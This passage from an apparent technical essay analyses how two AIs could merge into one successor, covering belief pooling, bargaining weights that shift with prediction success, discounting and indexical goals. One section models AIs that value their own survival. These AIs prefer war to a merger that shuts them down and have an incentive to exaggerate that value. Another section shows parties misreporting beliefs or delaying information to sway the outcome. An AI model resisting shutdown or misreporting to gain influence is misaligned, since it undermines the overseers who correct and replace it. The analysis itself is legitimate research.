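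P gives each of two disputed events, E and F, a probability of 90%, and S gives each 10%. A third event happens if a fair coin lands heads and E happens, or if the coin lands tails and F doesn't happen. P gives this third event a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½, and S also gives it ½. The group must then give it ½ too, which is possible only if the group considers E and F equally likely. The group's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the probabilities that its members give that event. Since the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, the group's probability must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

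Dai's successor followed this rule, with equal influence for each parent. Statisticians call it linear pooling, and Mongin had already criticized it with an example about private information. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. An observer asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew a white ball will think that the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer 10%. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even, but averaging the two answers still gives 10%.

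P and S could avoid this mistake by telling each other what they have seen before they combine their beliefs. Dai's proposal already has them transfer all their information to the successor. Linear pooling is then needed only for differences in their priors.

### Geometric pooling and the effect of news

Averaging also causes a problem when a group learns something. Under Bayes' rule, when news rules out some possibilities, an agent drops them and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion until they add up to 1. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group that keeps averaging its members' beliefs breaks this rule.

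He changes the duel slightly. Gentleman 1 still values winning at 1 and losing at −5, but gentleman 2 is so reckless that he values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Either gentleman 1 is stronger and would win, gentleman 2 is stronger and would win, or gentleman 2 has a superior weapon and would win. Gentleman 1 gives these possibilities probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and gentleman 2 gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Then both learn that there is no superior weapon.

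The group averages its two members' utilities, so it values a win by gentleman 1 at 0.5 and a win by gentleman 2 at −2. It will fight only if it thinks gentleman 1 has more than an 80% chance of winning. Dietrich compares linear pooling with geometric pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Whose view | Value of the duel before the news | Gentleman 1's chance after the news | Value of the duel after the news |
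|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 0.10 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0.85 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Group, linear pooling | −0.75 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric pooling | −0.74 | 80% | 0.01 |

Before the news, both groups reject the duel, against the unanimous wish of their members. After the news, the groups differ. The linear group started with a 50% probability that gentleman 1 is stronger and a 10% probability that gentleman 2 is. Bayes' rule would update these to 83% and 17%, making the duel worth 0.08. Instead, the group averages the gentlemen's new beliefs, gets 72% and 28%, and values the duel at −0.19. So the group slightly favored fighting if no weapon turned up, but prefers not to fight once it learns that none did.

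Geometric pooling avoids this because the group's relative odds for two possibilities depend only on its members' relative odds for those two. Gentleman 1 thinks he is 17 times as likely to be the stronger man as the weaker one, and gentleman 2 considers the two equally likely. The group's ratio is the square root of 17 × 1, or about 4.1. Ruling out the weapon doesn't change any of these ratios, so the group reaches the same beliefs whether it pools before or after the news. With linear pooling, the ratio is 5 if the group pools before the news and 2.6 if it pools after.

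Dietrich proves that taking a weighted sum of utilities and a geometric average of beliefs is essentially the only solution that meets three conditions when there are at least three possibilities. The group must update by Bayes' rule, its preferences must change smoothly as its members' preferences change, and it must be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are indifferent between them and hold the same beliefs about everything. Some members may still have more influence than others.

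For P and S, the problem is timing. They combine their beliefs only once, when they merge, and their successor can follow Bayes' rule from then on whichever pooling method they used. But if the two gentlemen use linear pooling, their successor will fight if they merge before hearing the news and won't if they merge afterward. Dietrich warns that members of a group like this may be able to manipulate it by delaying information. AIs could do the same by hurrying or delaying the merger. Geometric pooling removes this incentive, since the duel is worth 0.01 whether they merge before or after the news.

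### What geometric pooling gives up

The geometric rule can change a probability that both parties agree on. Suppose that P gives three possibilities 60%, 20% and 20%, and S gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. They agree about the third, but geometric pooling raises it to 22.4%, because the rule gives less weight to the possibilities they disagree about. Both parties are indifferent between a bet on the third possibility and a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize, yet their successor prefers the bet. This violates Gilboa and colleagues' condition.

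Dietrich replies that agreement on a probability can be spurious too. Some people believed that Brexit would harm the British economy because they thought government advisers had said so and were right. Others might believe it because they think the advisers said the opposite and were wrong. The two groups agree about the economy only because they disagree about what the advisers said and whether they were right. Dietrich expects that only a rule that copies one member's beliefs can satisfy both his condition on updating and the condition of Gilboa and colleagues.

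The result also depends on how finely the parties divide up the possibilities. If P and S treated the first two as one, each would give it 80%, and the third would stay at 20%. Linear pooling doesn't depend on the division in this way. Dietrich responds that people revise their own beliefs when they draw finer distinctions, so in practice the division affects the result under both rules. Still, P and S would have to agree on a list of possibilities before merging by the geometric rule, and each would prefer a list that favored its own view.

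The geometric rule does get Mongin's urn right, though, if the possibilities are distinguished finely enough. Someone who drew a white ball assigns zero probability to every possibility in which they drew a black one. If both people drew white, the only possibility neither rules out is two white balls, so its pooled probability is 100%.

The same feature gives each party a veto, which makes the result worse in the locked safe example. If each AI gives the other's guess no chance, the geometric rule gives both guesses a probability of 0. The successor is then certain that neither combination works, although each parent thought this only 10% likely. If each AI gives the other's guess a 1% chance, the successor gives each guess about 34%, which is still too low to justify spending a dollar. So neither repair would persuade Dai's AIs to merge. Both make the group's beliefs orderly by letting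 the group override its members, but these members can refuse to join.

### Parties with imprecise beliefs

An AI may not have an exact probability for every event, and we might expect vaguer beliefs to be easier to reconcile. In a model from the economist Truman Bewley, an agent has a range of probabilities and considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the range. If each option has the higher expected utility in some part of the range, the agent doesn't rank them.

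Earlier work on this model found that a group can respect its members' shared preferences and give every member a nonzero weight if their probability ranges overlap. If P puts the chance of E between 50% and 70%, and S puts it between 60% and 80%, the successor can use the range from 60% to 70%. If the ranges don't overlap, the successor has to give some party a weight of 0 to respect the shared preferences.

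Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that when plausibility comes in degrees, a group can take every member's preferences into account only if all members share a most plausible probability distribution. Overlap among the distributions they take seriously is not enough. Each agent assigns every distribution a penalty, which is 0 for the distributions it finds most plausible and larger for the others. It accepts one option over another if, under every distribution, the first option's expected utility falls short of the second's by no more than the penalty. If P's most plausible figure is 60% and S's is 65%, the successor must ignore one of them, even if both take every figure from 50% to 80% seriously.

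We might also want a successor to respect its parents' shared doubts. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study the requirement that a group shouldn't consider X at least as good as Y if no member does. They illustrate it with two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one state of the world, the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the chance of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%.

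At 80%, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 at 20%. The new requirement therefore stops the group from favoring the status quo. But the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that counts them equally must favor the status quo. Ann and Bob's unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs are identical, because each relies on a different part of the same range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the requirement makes a group count only one member's utility, unless all the members it counts assign the same exact probability to each state. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, the same requirement does not produce this result when members are unsure of their utilities rather than the probabilities.

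The proposed repair limits the requirement to options on which the members' tastes don't conflict. The group must then take account of every combination of its members' plausible beliefs. For example, if Ann puts the chance of the first state between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%, the group can use any single figure from 30% to 60%. This gives P and S some guidance where they want the same thing, but none where their goals conflict.

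### AIs that merge for their own benefit

The case against respecting spurious unanimity comes from asking what a society, or someone acting for it, should do. Mongin's observer needs reasons that could justify a decision on everyone's behalf. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to fight as a justification for the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

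P and S each decide whether to merge using their own goals and beliefs, not the judgment of this kind of observer. Each of Dai's AIs expects to lose 0.7 if their successor ignores the safe. An impartial judge would call their agreement spurious, but that gives neither AI a reason to accept the loss. For them, the full Pareto condition is closer to a prediction than to a moral principle, because they have no reason to build one design for the successor when both expect more from another.

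The design they would choose calculates P's expected utility from P's beliefs and S's from S's beliefs, then adds the two, so it has no single set of beliefs. This is equivalent to letting the bargaining weights change with the evidence. In the case of the safe, each guess has a value of 2.7, and the merged AI tries both. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this design, because they concern groups that have one set of beliefs and value each outcome the same way in every state of the world. According to Dietrich, the economists Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi showed in 2006 that a group can respect all unanimous preferences if the value it puts on an outcome may depend on the state.

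This successor would also fight the duel and spend two dollars on a safe that can repay at most one of its parents. Before P agrees to such a bet, it has a selfish reason to ask why S is so confident. If S has seen something that P hasn't, P should change its mind by its own standards, as the people with the urn would if they heard each other's answers. A disagreement is worth building into the successor only if it remains after this exchange. A difference in priors can remain, and then each AI will see the bet as a good one.

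The objection is stronger when someone other than the merging parties chooses the merger or pays for it. A company that builds one joint system for two clients is in the position of Mongin's observer. It can't justify a gamble with their shared assets by pointing out that both clients expect to win. It could better justify using one of the two repairs, even though each client might have preferred the gamble.

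Such a company would first have to find out whether the clients' agreement is spurious, and their choices may not reveal this. An AI that declines to bet on E may think E unlikely, or it may think E likely but have little use for the prize if E happens. Dietrich notes that we can't separate beliefs from values by observing choices unless we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Some economists conclude that spurious unanimity has no clear meaning and keep the full Pareto condition. Others become more suspicious of every unanimous preference. Inspecting an AI's beliefs directly would avoid the need to rely on its choices, but P and S would then need a way to verify the findings.

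## How the weights shift as predictions succeed or fail

P and S would each rather build a successor that calculates P's expected utility from P's beliefs and S's from S's beliefs. As this successor learns about the world, it comes to favor whichever parent predicted its observations better, although neither parent's goal includes this shift. Critch derived the exact rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and Critch and Russell restated it the same year.

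### The rule and where it comes from

The model runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the successor makes an observation and then acts. It remembers everything it has seen and done, and its plan gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for every possible history. P and S agree on which actions and observations are possible. They may disagree about the rest of how the world works, including what states it can be in, how actions change those states, and how likely each state is to produce a given observation.

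The successor can also choose between whole plans at random before it starts. This makes the set of reachable expected utilities convex, so the earlier argument from the Pareto frontier still applies. Every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes w_P times P's expected utility plus w_S times S's, where each party's expected utility is now calculated using that party's own beliefs.

To see what such a plan does partway through, we can split each expected utility into pieces, one for each possible history. A history contributes the probability that P gives it, multiplied by the utility that P would expect after it. The same goes for S. So once a particular history has occurred, the best action a is the one that maximizes

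w_P · Pr_P(history) · E_P(a) + w_S · Pr_S(history) · E_S(a).

Pr_P(history) is the probability P would have assigned, at the time of the merger, to the observations so far, taking the successor's actions as given. E_P(a) is the utility P would now expect if the successor took action a and then followed its plan. Since E_P(a) depends on later actions, we find the plan by working backward from the last step.

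In effect, the successor multiplies each party's bargaining weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. If P gave the observations so far a probability of 20% and S gave them 5%, P's weight relative to S's has quadrupled. If the parties share the same beliefs, both weights shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the result is Harsanyi's sum.

Critch and Russell derive the rule from what they call the mixture lemma. It uses an imaginary hidden coin, biased according to the bargaining weights, that decides which of two worlds the successor is in. In one, P's beliefs about how things work are true and the right goal is paperclips. In the other, S's beliefs are true and the right goal is staples. A Pareto-optimal plan for P and S is then an optimal plan for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. That agent would use Bayes' rule to update its probability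 for each world, and these probabilities are the shifting weights. Because the coin determines both the facts and the right goal, evidence about the facts is also evidence about the goal. Critch speculates that people who feel they have found the answer to a moral question by observing the world may be updating in a similar way.

### A bet on the color of a cake

Alice and Bob share a robot that will see a cake and immediately divide it. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color.

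If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the color doesn't change what any slice is worth.

| Robot's weights | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, Alice's below 1/3 | 0 | 30 |
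| Fixed, Alice's between 1/3 and 2/3 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed, Alice's above 2/3 | 30 | 0 |
| Start at 50:50 and shift | 27 | 27 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, so it could use the color to break the tie. But either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

With shifting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, changing the ratio from 50:50 to 90:10. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 (0.9 × 30), splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. A green cake has the opposite effect.

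Splitting always scores 20, because the weights add up to 1. Giving Alice everything scores 30 times Alice's weight, so the robot splits the cake unless one weight passes 2/3. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the weights would move to 60:40 and the robot would still split the cake. Alice and Bob would both prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

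A wager produces the same shift. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 50 tokens each and spread them over the colors according to their beliefs. Alice puts 45 on red and 5 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, they split the pot of 100 in proportion to their stakes on red, so Alice gets 90 and Bob gets 10. The blog post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* points out that this is equivalent to Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake.

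The post calls it odd that self-interested parties would bet influence this way. A small change in weight often alters nothing, while a change past a tipping point alters everything, but the formula treats the two alike. The post concludes that the parties are betting for the common good. The cake example suggests a simpler explanation. Alice's weight is the rate at which the robot trades her utility against Bob's, not something she owns and spends like money. A move to 60:40 leaves Bob no worse off, and the tipping point at 2/3 is exactly where the bet becomes worth more than 20 to both.

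### Two guesses at one safe

The rule would also remove the obstacle to merging for Dai's two AIs, which are each 90% sure of a different combination for the safe. Suppose each gives the other's guess a 1% chance. If P's combination works, the weights move from 50:50 to about 99:1 in P's favor, and the successor uses the contents for P's goal. If S's combination works, the successor uses them for S's goal. Each AI therefore expects to do as well by merging as by staying separate.

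The shift in weights is essential here. Suppose half the contents is worth half as much as the whole, and the successor divides the contents equally whichever combination works. Each AI would then expect only about 1.37 (0.91 × 1.5), less than the 2 its dollar is worth elsewhere.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small agent that follows the rule. The agent moves across a grid that represents a frozen lake with two goals. One party, the optimist, wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other, the pessimist, wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five leaves the agent on an unintended neighboring square. The researchers computed the agent's plan approximately, using 331 sample points for its beliefs, and then placed it in a world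 that matched one party's view.

In the world without slips, the agent first set off toward goal 2. The optimist considered each successful move 1.25 times as likely as the pessimist did (1/0.8), so after eight successes the optimist's relative weight had grown about sixfold. At the ninth frame, the agent turned toward goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move went wrong. The optimist had given this no chance, so the optimist's weight fell to 0 and the agent went to goal 2. Nothing the successor sees later can raise a weight of 0.

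Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expectations at each point on the agent's path by running 100 simulations from that point in a world that matched the loser's beliefs. In the first run, the pessimist's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the second, the optimist's expectations collapsed after the first slip.

These runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because the researchers supplied both parties' beliefs and neither party could object. But they suggest that the losing party may get little warning. The pessimist's weight had been falling since the first move, yet the pessimist expected no harm until the agent changed direction.

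### What a poor predictor loses

Small errors in prediction add up. Suppose the successor observes a daily event for 100 days and then divides the resource between P and S, who have square-root utilities and start with equal weights. P thinks the event happens on 60% of days, S thinks it happens on 50%, and both treat the days as independent. Each expects a utility of about 0.88 from this arrangement, compared with 0.707 from an even split, so both accept the arrangement.

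If the event happens on 60 of the 100 days, P's relative weight grows about 7.5-fold, and S gets less than 2% of the resource, for a utility of 0.13. If the resource were divided after about 41 days at the same rate, S would get 16%, which it values as much as an even chance of winning a war. After a year at that rate, P's relative weight would have grown more than 1,500-fold.

S loses so much because its prior gives P's view zero probability. If S had instead given P's view a 50% chance of being right, S's probability for any sequence of events would be at least half of P's. P's relative weight could then never more than double, and S would keep at least 20% of the resource. An AI can therefore limit its losses by giving its rival's theory substantial probability before it merges.

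A similar process happens in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study traders who are equally patient, have logarithmic utility, and divide their investments according to their beliefs. The traders' shares of total wealth change by Bayes' rule, just as the successor's weights do. If one trader has the correct beliefs and the others don't, that trader's share approaches 100%.

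Shifting the weights avoids the exclusions that Nakamura found, but a party may still end up with almost no influence. It would then want to renegotiate, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that such bets help only if the parties will uphold the deal after losing them.

Suppose Bob can insist on a split if the cake is red, but Alice has to accept the result if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than the 20 she would get without a bet. If Alice can insist too, the robot always splits the cake and neither of them gains from the bet. A full merger avoids this problem because S no longer has anything to fight or bargain with. Two companies or countries that share an AI still have their own lawyers and armies, so the rule is less stable for them.

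Critch doesn't recommend the rule as a fair one. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he described a conflict between fairness and cooperation. Letting people bet on their beliefs makes a joint project attractive to more of them, but some join only because they are mistaken. For example, if Filan had known that the service recording their interview was careless with private data and Critch had not, Critch would have agreed to something he might otherwise have refused. He worried most that somebody would simply run the formula, and that people would agree to a plan that looked excellent by their own beliefs and then be badly hurt.

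Filan replied that the stock market also rewards people who know more, and that it has lasted. Critch pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that many people object to how much wealth goes to those best at predicting where other wealth will go. Filan noted that an investor who knows little can buy a fund that holds the whole market. Someone who shares an AI could get similar protection only if the parties built it into the successor, perhaps as a minimum weight.

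However, if neither Alice's weight nor Bob's could fall below 1/3, the robot would always split the cake, and they could not make the bet they both wanted. Whether this makes them worse off depends on whose probabilities we use. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that Pareto optimality judged by the parties' initial beliefs is the wrong standard when those beliefs differ, because at least one party must be mistaken and would choose differently if it knew better.

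In one example from Blume and colleagues, two people with logarithmic utility disagree about which of two states will occur. One gives the first state a 60% chance, and the other gives it 40%. After they trade, each gets 60% of the goods in the state they think more likely. If the true probability of each state is between about 45% and 55%, both would have done better with an even split, because the bet gave them too little in return for the risk. Blume and colleagues suggest that limits on borrowing or costs on trading could help, but they also show that no single alternative is better for everyone whatever the truth turns out to be. P and S have no reason to want such limits when they merge, because each expects to win the bet, but a developer that builds the successor on their behalf might want them.

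### What the parties must know about each other

The theorem assumes that when P and S build the successor, each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on, and that neither wants to change its mind as a result. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior can't disagree about the probability of an event once they have such common knowledge of each other's views. So if P and S still disagree, their priors must differ.

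Critch finds it easy to believe that people have different priors, because their genes and cultures differ before they meet. He is less sure that they have common knowledge of their disagreements. In his experience, a longer conversation always reveals a confusion, a misunderstanding or a difference in information. For example, two people arguing about whether we need privacy from AI may trace their dispute to a prediction about who will be distressed, but not have agreed on what counts as distress. If this is right, the theorem's central assumption rarely holds between people. AIs that can inspect each other's beliefs might come closer to meeting it.

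When the assumption fails, the rule can reward a party for withholding information. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, Critch suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in return for what he knows.

A party can also gain by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose that Alice is only 60% sure the cake is red, Bob is still 90% sure it is green, and the weights start at 50:50. If Alice is honest, the robot gives her the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, so her expected utility is 18 (0.6 × 30). If she claims to be 50% sure, she still gets all of a red cake, but a green cake moves the weights only to 36:64, so the robot splits it. Her expected utility rises to 26 (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20), and Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

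Both plans are Pareto-optimal, yet each leaves one person with less than the 20 that a simple split would guarantee. The rule specifies how the weights should change, but not which plan the parties should pick. Here they could toss a coin between the two plans, which would give Alice an expected 22 and Bob 22.5.

The model also doesn't account for agents that change their minds by thinking. An ideal Bayesian draws every conclusion from its data at once, but real people and computers can't. Suppose the successor works out, by calculation alone, that neither combination can open the safe. The rule would still have it spend two dollars, because it must judge each guess by the prior of the parent that made it. Critch considers this a major shortcoming. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis makes the related objection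 that the rule gives poor results for the group when the successor knows more than its parents, and recommends trying to reconcile their beliefs instead.

### Unequal patience

Weights can also drift when the parties agree about every probability but discount the future at different rates. Suppose P's discount factor is 0.99, meaning it values a benefit one step from now at 99% of the same benefit today, and S's is 0.95. At the merger, P values a benefit at step 50 at about 60% of its full value (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), while S values it at about 8%. By then, P's weight relative to S's has grown about 7.9-fold, so weights that started at 50:50 have moved to 89:11.

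This drift can benefit both parties, since S wants its staples early and P can wait for its paperclips. Suppose each party's total discounted utility runs from 0 to 1 and the bargaining weights are equal. If the first step accounts for 5% of S's total and 1% of P's, S starts with five times as much influence, and P overtakes it after 39 steps. Both do better by their own standards than if the successor divided each step's resources equally. Both can foresee the whole path, so neither is deceived, but once S has had its early staples, it would still like to start again from the original weights.

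A successor needs some memory to follow such a plan. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Added together, the two objectives give these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
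| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But if it gives work and play equal weights again each day, it faces the same choice each day, keeps playing, and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

The remedy is to multiply play's weight by 0.5 and work's by 0.9 after the first day. With these weights, starting work scores 2.70 and another day of play scores 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. Its surroundings look the same on both days, so it can't know which weights to use unless it remembers that a day has passed.

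Pitis proves that this problem is general. To respect both parties' preferences, the successor must discount the future as P does in choices that affect only P, and as S does in choices that affect only S. It can't do both and also stick to its plans if its decisions depend only on the present situation. It can if it also stores one extra number per party, updated at each step, so it doesn't need to store its whole history.

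Following the original weights forever gives the time of the merger priority over all later times. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade by having the successor move them partway toward a fresh baseline at each step. In one version of the example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. If it keeps 98% of the old weighting at each step, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. By its original preferences, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the original plan. P and S could use the same method to limit what a poor predictor loses, although they would have to accept smaller bets.

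Patience and accuracy can also offset each other. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine which consumers survive in the long run under any Pareto-optimal allocation. For independent events with fixed odds, *The Market Organism* defines each trader's survival index as the logarithm of the discount factor minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing. Suppose an event happens on 60% of days. An AI that correctly expects this but has a discount factor of 0.95 scores about −0.051. An AI that wrongly expects 50% but has a discount factor of 0.99 scores about −0.030, so the patient AI ends up with nearly everything despite its worse predictions.

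## Goals that refer to oneself or to different models of the world

A weighted sum adds P's utility for an outcome to S's utility for the same outcome. This has been easy so far because both AIs agree on what counts as a paperclip. It becomes harder when the same words mean different things to each AI, or when one AI's model of the world includes things that the other's lacks.

Even Dai's case of the two AIs that each need 60% of the accessible universe has a mild form of this problem. Dai noted that they conflict only if their definitions of "accessible universe" overlap enough. What an AI can reach depends on where it is, so AIs in distant galaxies mean different regions by the phrase. If the two regions are equally large, both AIs can succeed as long as the regions overlap by no more than 80%. At exactly 80%, each AI has 20% of its region to itself and needs another 40% from the shared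 part, so the two AIs use up all of it. A successor that copied the phrase word for word would apply it to the region the successor can reach, which might differ from both AIs' regions.

### Two AIs that both want control

Suppose that P and S no longer care about products. Each has a utility of 1 if "I control the resource" and 0 otherwise. This goal is indexical, meaning that the outcome that satisfies it depends on who holds it. If the successor copies both goals literally, "I" refers to the successor in each of them. The successor then satisfies both copies by keeping the resource, whatever the bargaining weights are, but neither P nor S gets what it wanted.

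A comment under Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares selfish values to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where on its disk to find some data. The number points to different data if we move it to another computer, but still points to the same data if we move the whole computer.

We can prevent the change by replacing "I" with a name, so that the goals are "P controls the resource" and "S controls the resource". This restores the conflict. The successor can achieve either goal only by rebuilding the parent it names and giving that parent the resource. As with Dai's paperclip and staple targets, P and S would have to toss a coin before building the successor. Each would then have a 50% chance of control, the same as in an evenly matched fight that one of them is certain to win. They gain from the toss only if a fight might leave neither of them in control.

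P must choose between the two translations before the merger, so it judges them by its present goal, in which "I" means P. It will accept the literal copy only if it already counts the successor as itself. Otherwise it expects a utility of 0 from a successor that keeps the resource, so it will insist that the merged goal refer to P by name. S will likewise insist on its own name. The choice is easier for an AI that wants control only as a means of making paperclips, because it can leave out "I" and ask for paperclips.

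### How an agent comes to be selfish

What "I" means in an AI's goal depends on how the AI works. Dai describes three possible designs for a selfish agent, and a merger would affect each differently:

- The agent cares only about its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is like this, because it maximizes the rewards that arrive through its input channel. A successor with a copy of this goal would care about its own input channel.
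- The agent's utility function contains a detailed description of the agent, fixed when it was created. The description picks out the same agent wherever we copy it.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. A successor that inherited the records of both P and S would have a history that nobody else shares, so it would end up caring only about itself.

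Dai argues that agents of the first and last designs would not endorse their own design on reflection. Another comment gives the example of an agent that cares about its own perceptions and is about to split into two copies. After the split, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for its twin. Before the split, the agent could become either copy, so it expects 0.5 units from the selfish choice and 1 unit from the generous one, and it wants the chooser to be generous. But after the split, the chooser cares only about its own pleasure and takes the 1 unit. The agent would therefore prefer to rewrite itself before the split.

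Dai expects an AI whose values change with its observations to preserve its current values by adopting a fixed description of what it now cares about. If so, P and S may already have fixed descriptions before they discuss a merger, and neither will accept a merged utility function that copies the word "I" literally.

According to Dai, a human might instead decide that the changes were a mistake and undo them. Someone who undid the changes back to before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. If P and S both did this, they might have nothing to fight about. But an AI that uses its present goal to judge whether to undo the changes has no reason to do so.

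A fixed description also has to work in the successor's model of the world. In *ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Dai points out that a person can be selfish just by giving special treatment to the object labeled "SELF" in their mental model of the world. An AI that models the world as particles has no such label, so it would need to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself. P and S would have to agree on whether "P" means certain hardware, one running program or any copy of that program.

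### What an AI loses when it is replaced

An AI may also value its own continued running. In the original example, each AI's utility is the square root of its share of the resource, and war is worth 0.4 to each. Suppose that P gains an extra 0.3 if it keeps running, and that the loser of a war is destroyed. War is then worth 0.55 to P (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3). An even merger, in which P shuts down, is still better for P at 0.707, but its alternative to merging has improved, so the Nash solution raises its share from 50% to about 58%. The larger share in effect compensates P for shutting down, which gives P a reason to exaggerate how much it values continuing to run.

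If each AI values its own continued running at 0.7, war is worth 0.75 to each. No division of the resource by a successor gives both that much, so they would rather fight than merge and shut down. They would prefer a secure border to either option, since it would give each half the resource and let both keep running.

Keeping the parents running, without any power, could take much less of the resource. If the successor uses 1% of the resource to run each parent and divides the rest equally, each parent gets a utility of 0.7 from its product and another 0.7 from survival. This works because both AIs can keep running at once. It would not work if each wanted to control everything. Dai's variant, in which each AI rewrites its own goal and nobody shuts down, would also suit an AI that identifies with its hardware or its memories, but not one that identifies with its goal.

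People disagree about whether AIs will care about survival for its own sake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they will not. Living things have to keep taking in resources and getting rid of waste to exist, and their values evolved to serve that need. AI has no such need, so on this view it doesn't value survival for its own sake. P would still want to survive to make paperclips, but it loses that reason once it trusts a successor to make them.

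The argument rules out one source of self-preservation, but AIs might acquire it from people. Kulveit (2025), in *do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, agrees that AIs don't need to think of themselves as a single instance, but warns that they might do so because humans are shaping them to resemble humans. Language models learn from text by people who mostly want to live. The obstacle to merging may therefore depend on how developers train AIs. An AI that learns to identify with all its copies, or with its goal, would lose less by merging.

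### Carrying a goal from one model to another

P and S may also have models of the world that contain different objects. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house and whose utility function applies to a list of everyday objects. A prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, which has no coins in it, and the robot crashes because the objects its utility function applies to are no longer in the model.

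De Blanc (2011) named this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own observations, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we want agents to change the world, and an agent that cares only about a reward signal may tamper with the signal.

De Blanc instead proposes a map from the new model to the old one. Each model has a finite list of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state, which then produces an observation, and both steps may involve chance. For each state in the new model, the map gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The utility of each state in the new model is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

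A program searches for the map together with a second map in the opposite direction. It chooses the pair by comparing the models' predictions, without using the names of the states. If we start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations.

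De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. At first it believes the corridor has four locations, but then it learns that there are five. The program matched each end of the new model with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as we would hope.

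The method works less well for other goals. Suppose P has the four-location model and values each step to the right equally, with utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. S has the five-location model and values each step to the left equally. They build a successor with S's model and equal weights.

| Location | Matching location in P's model | P's translated utility | S's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
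| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The successor goes to location 2, which suits S better than it suits P. If P had known about the fifth location from the start and still liked each step equally, every location would have scored 0.50. The outcome was therefore determined solely by the translation, which made the steps near the ends worth twice as much to P as those in the middle.

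### Where the method fails

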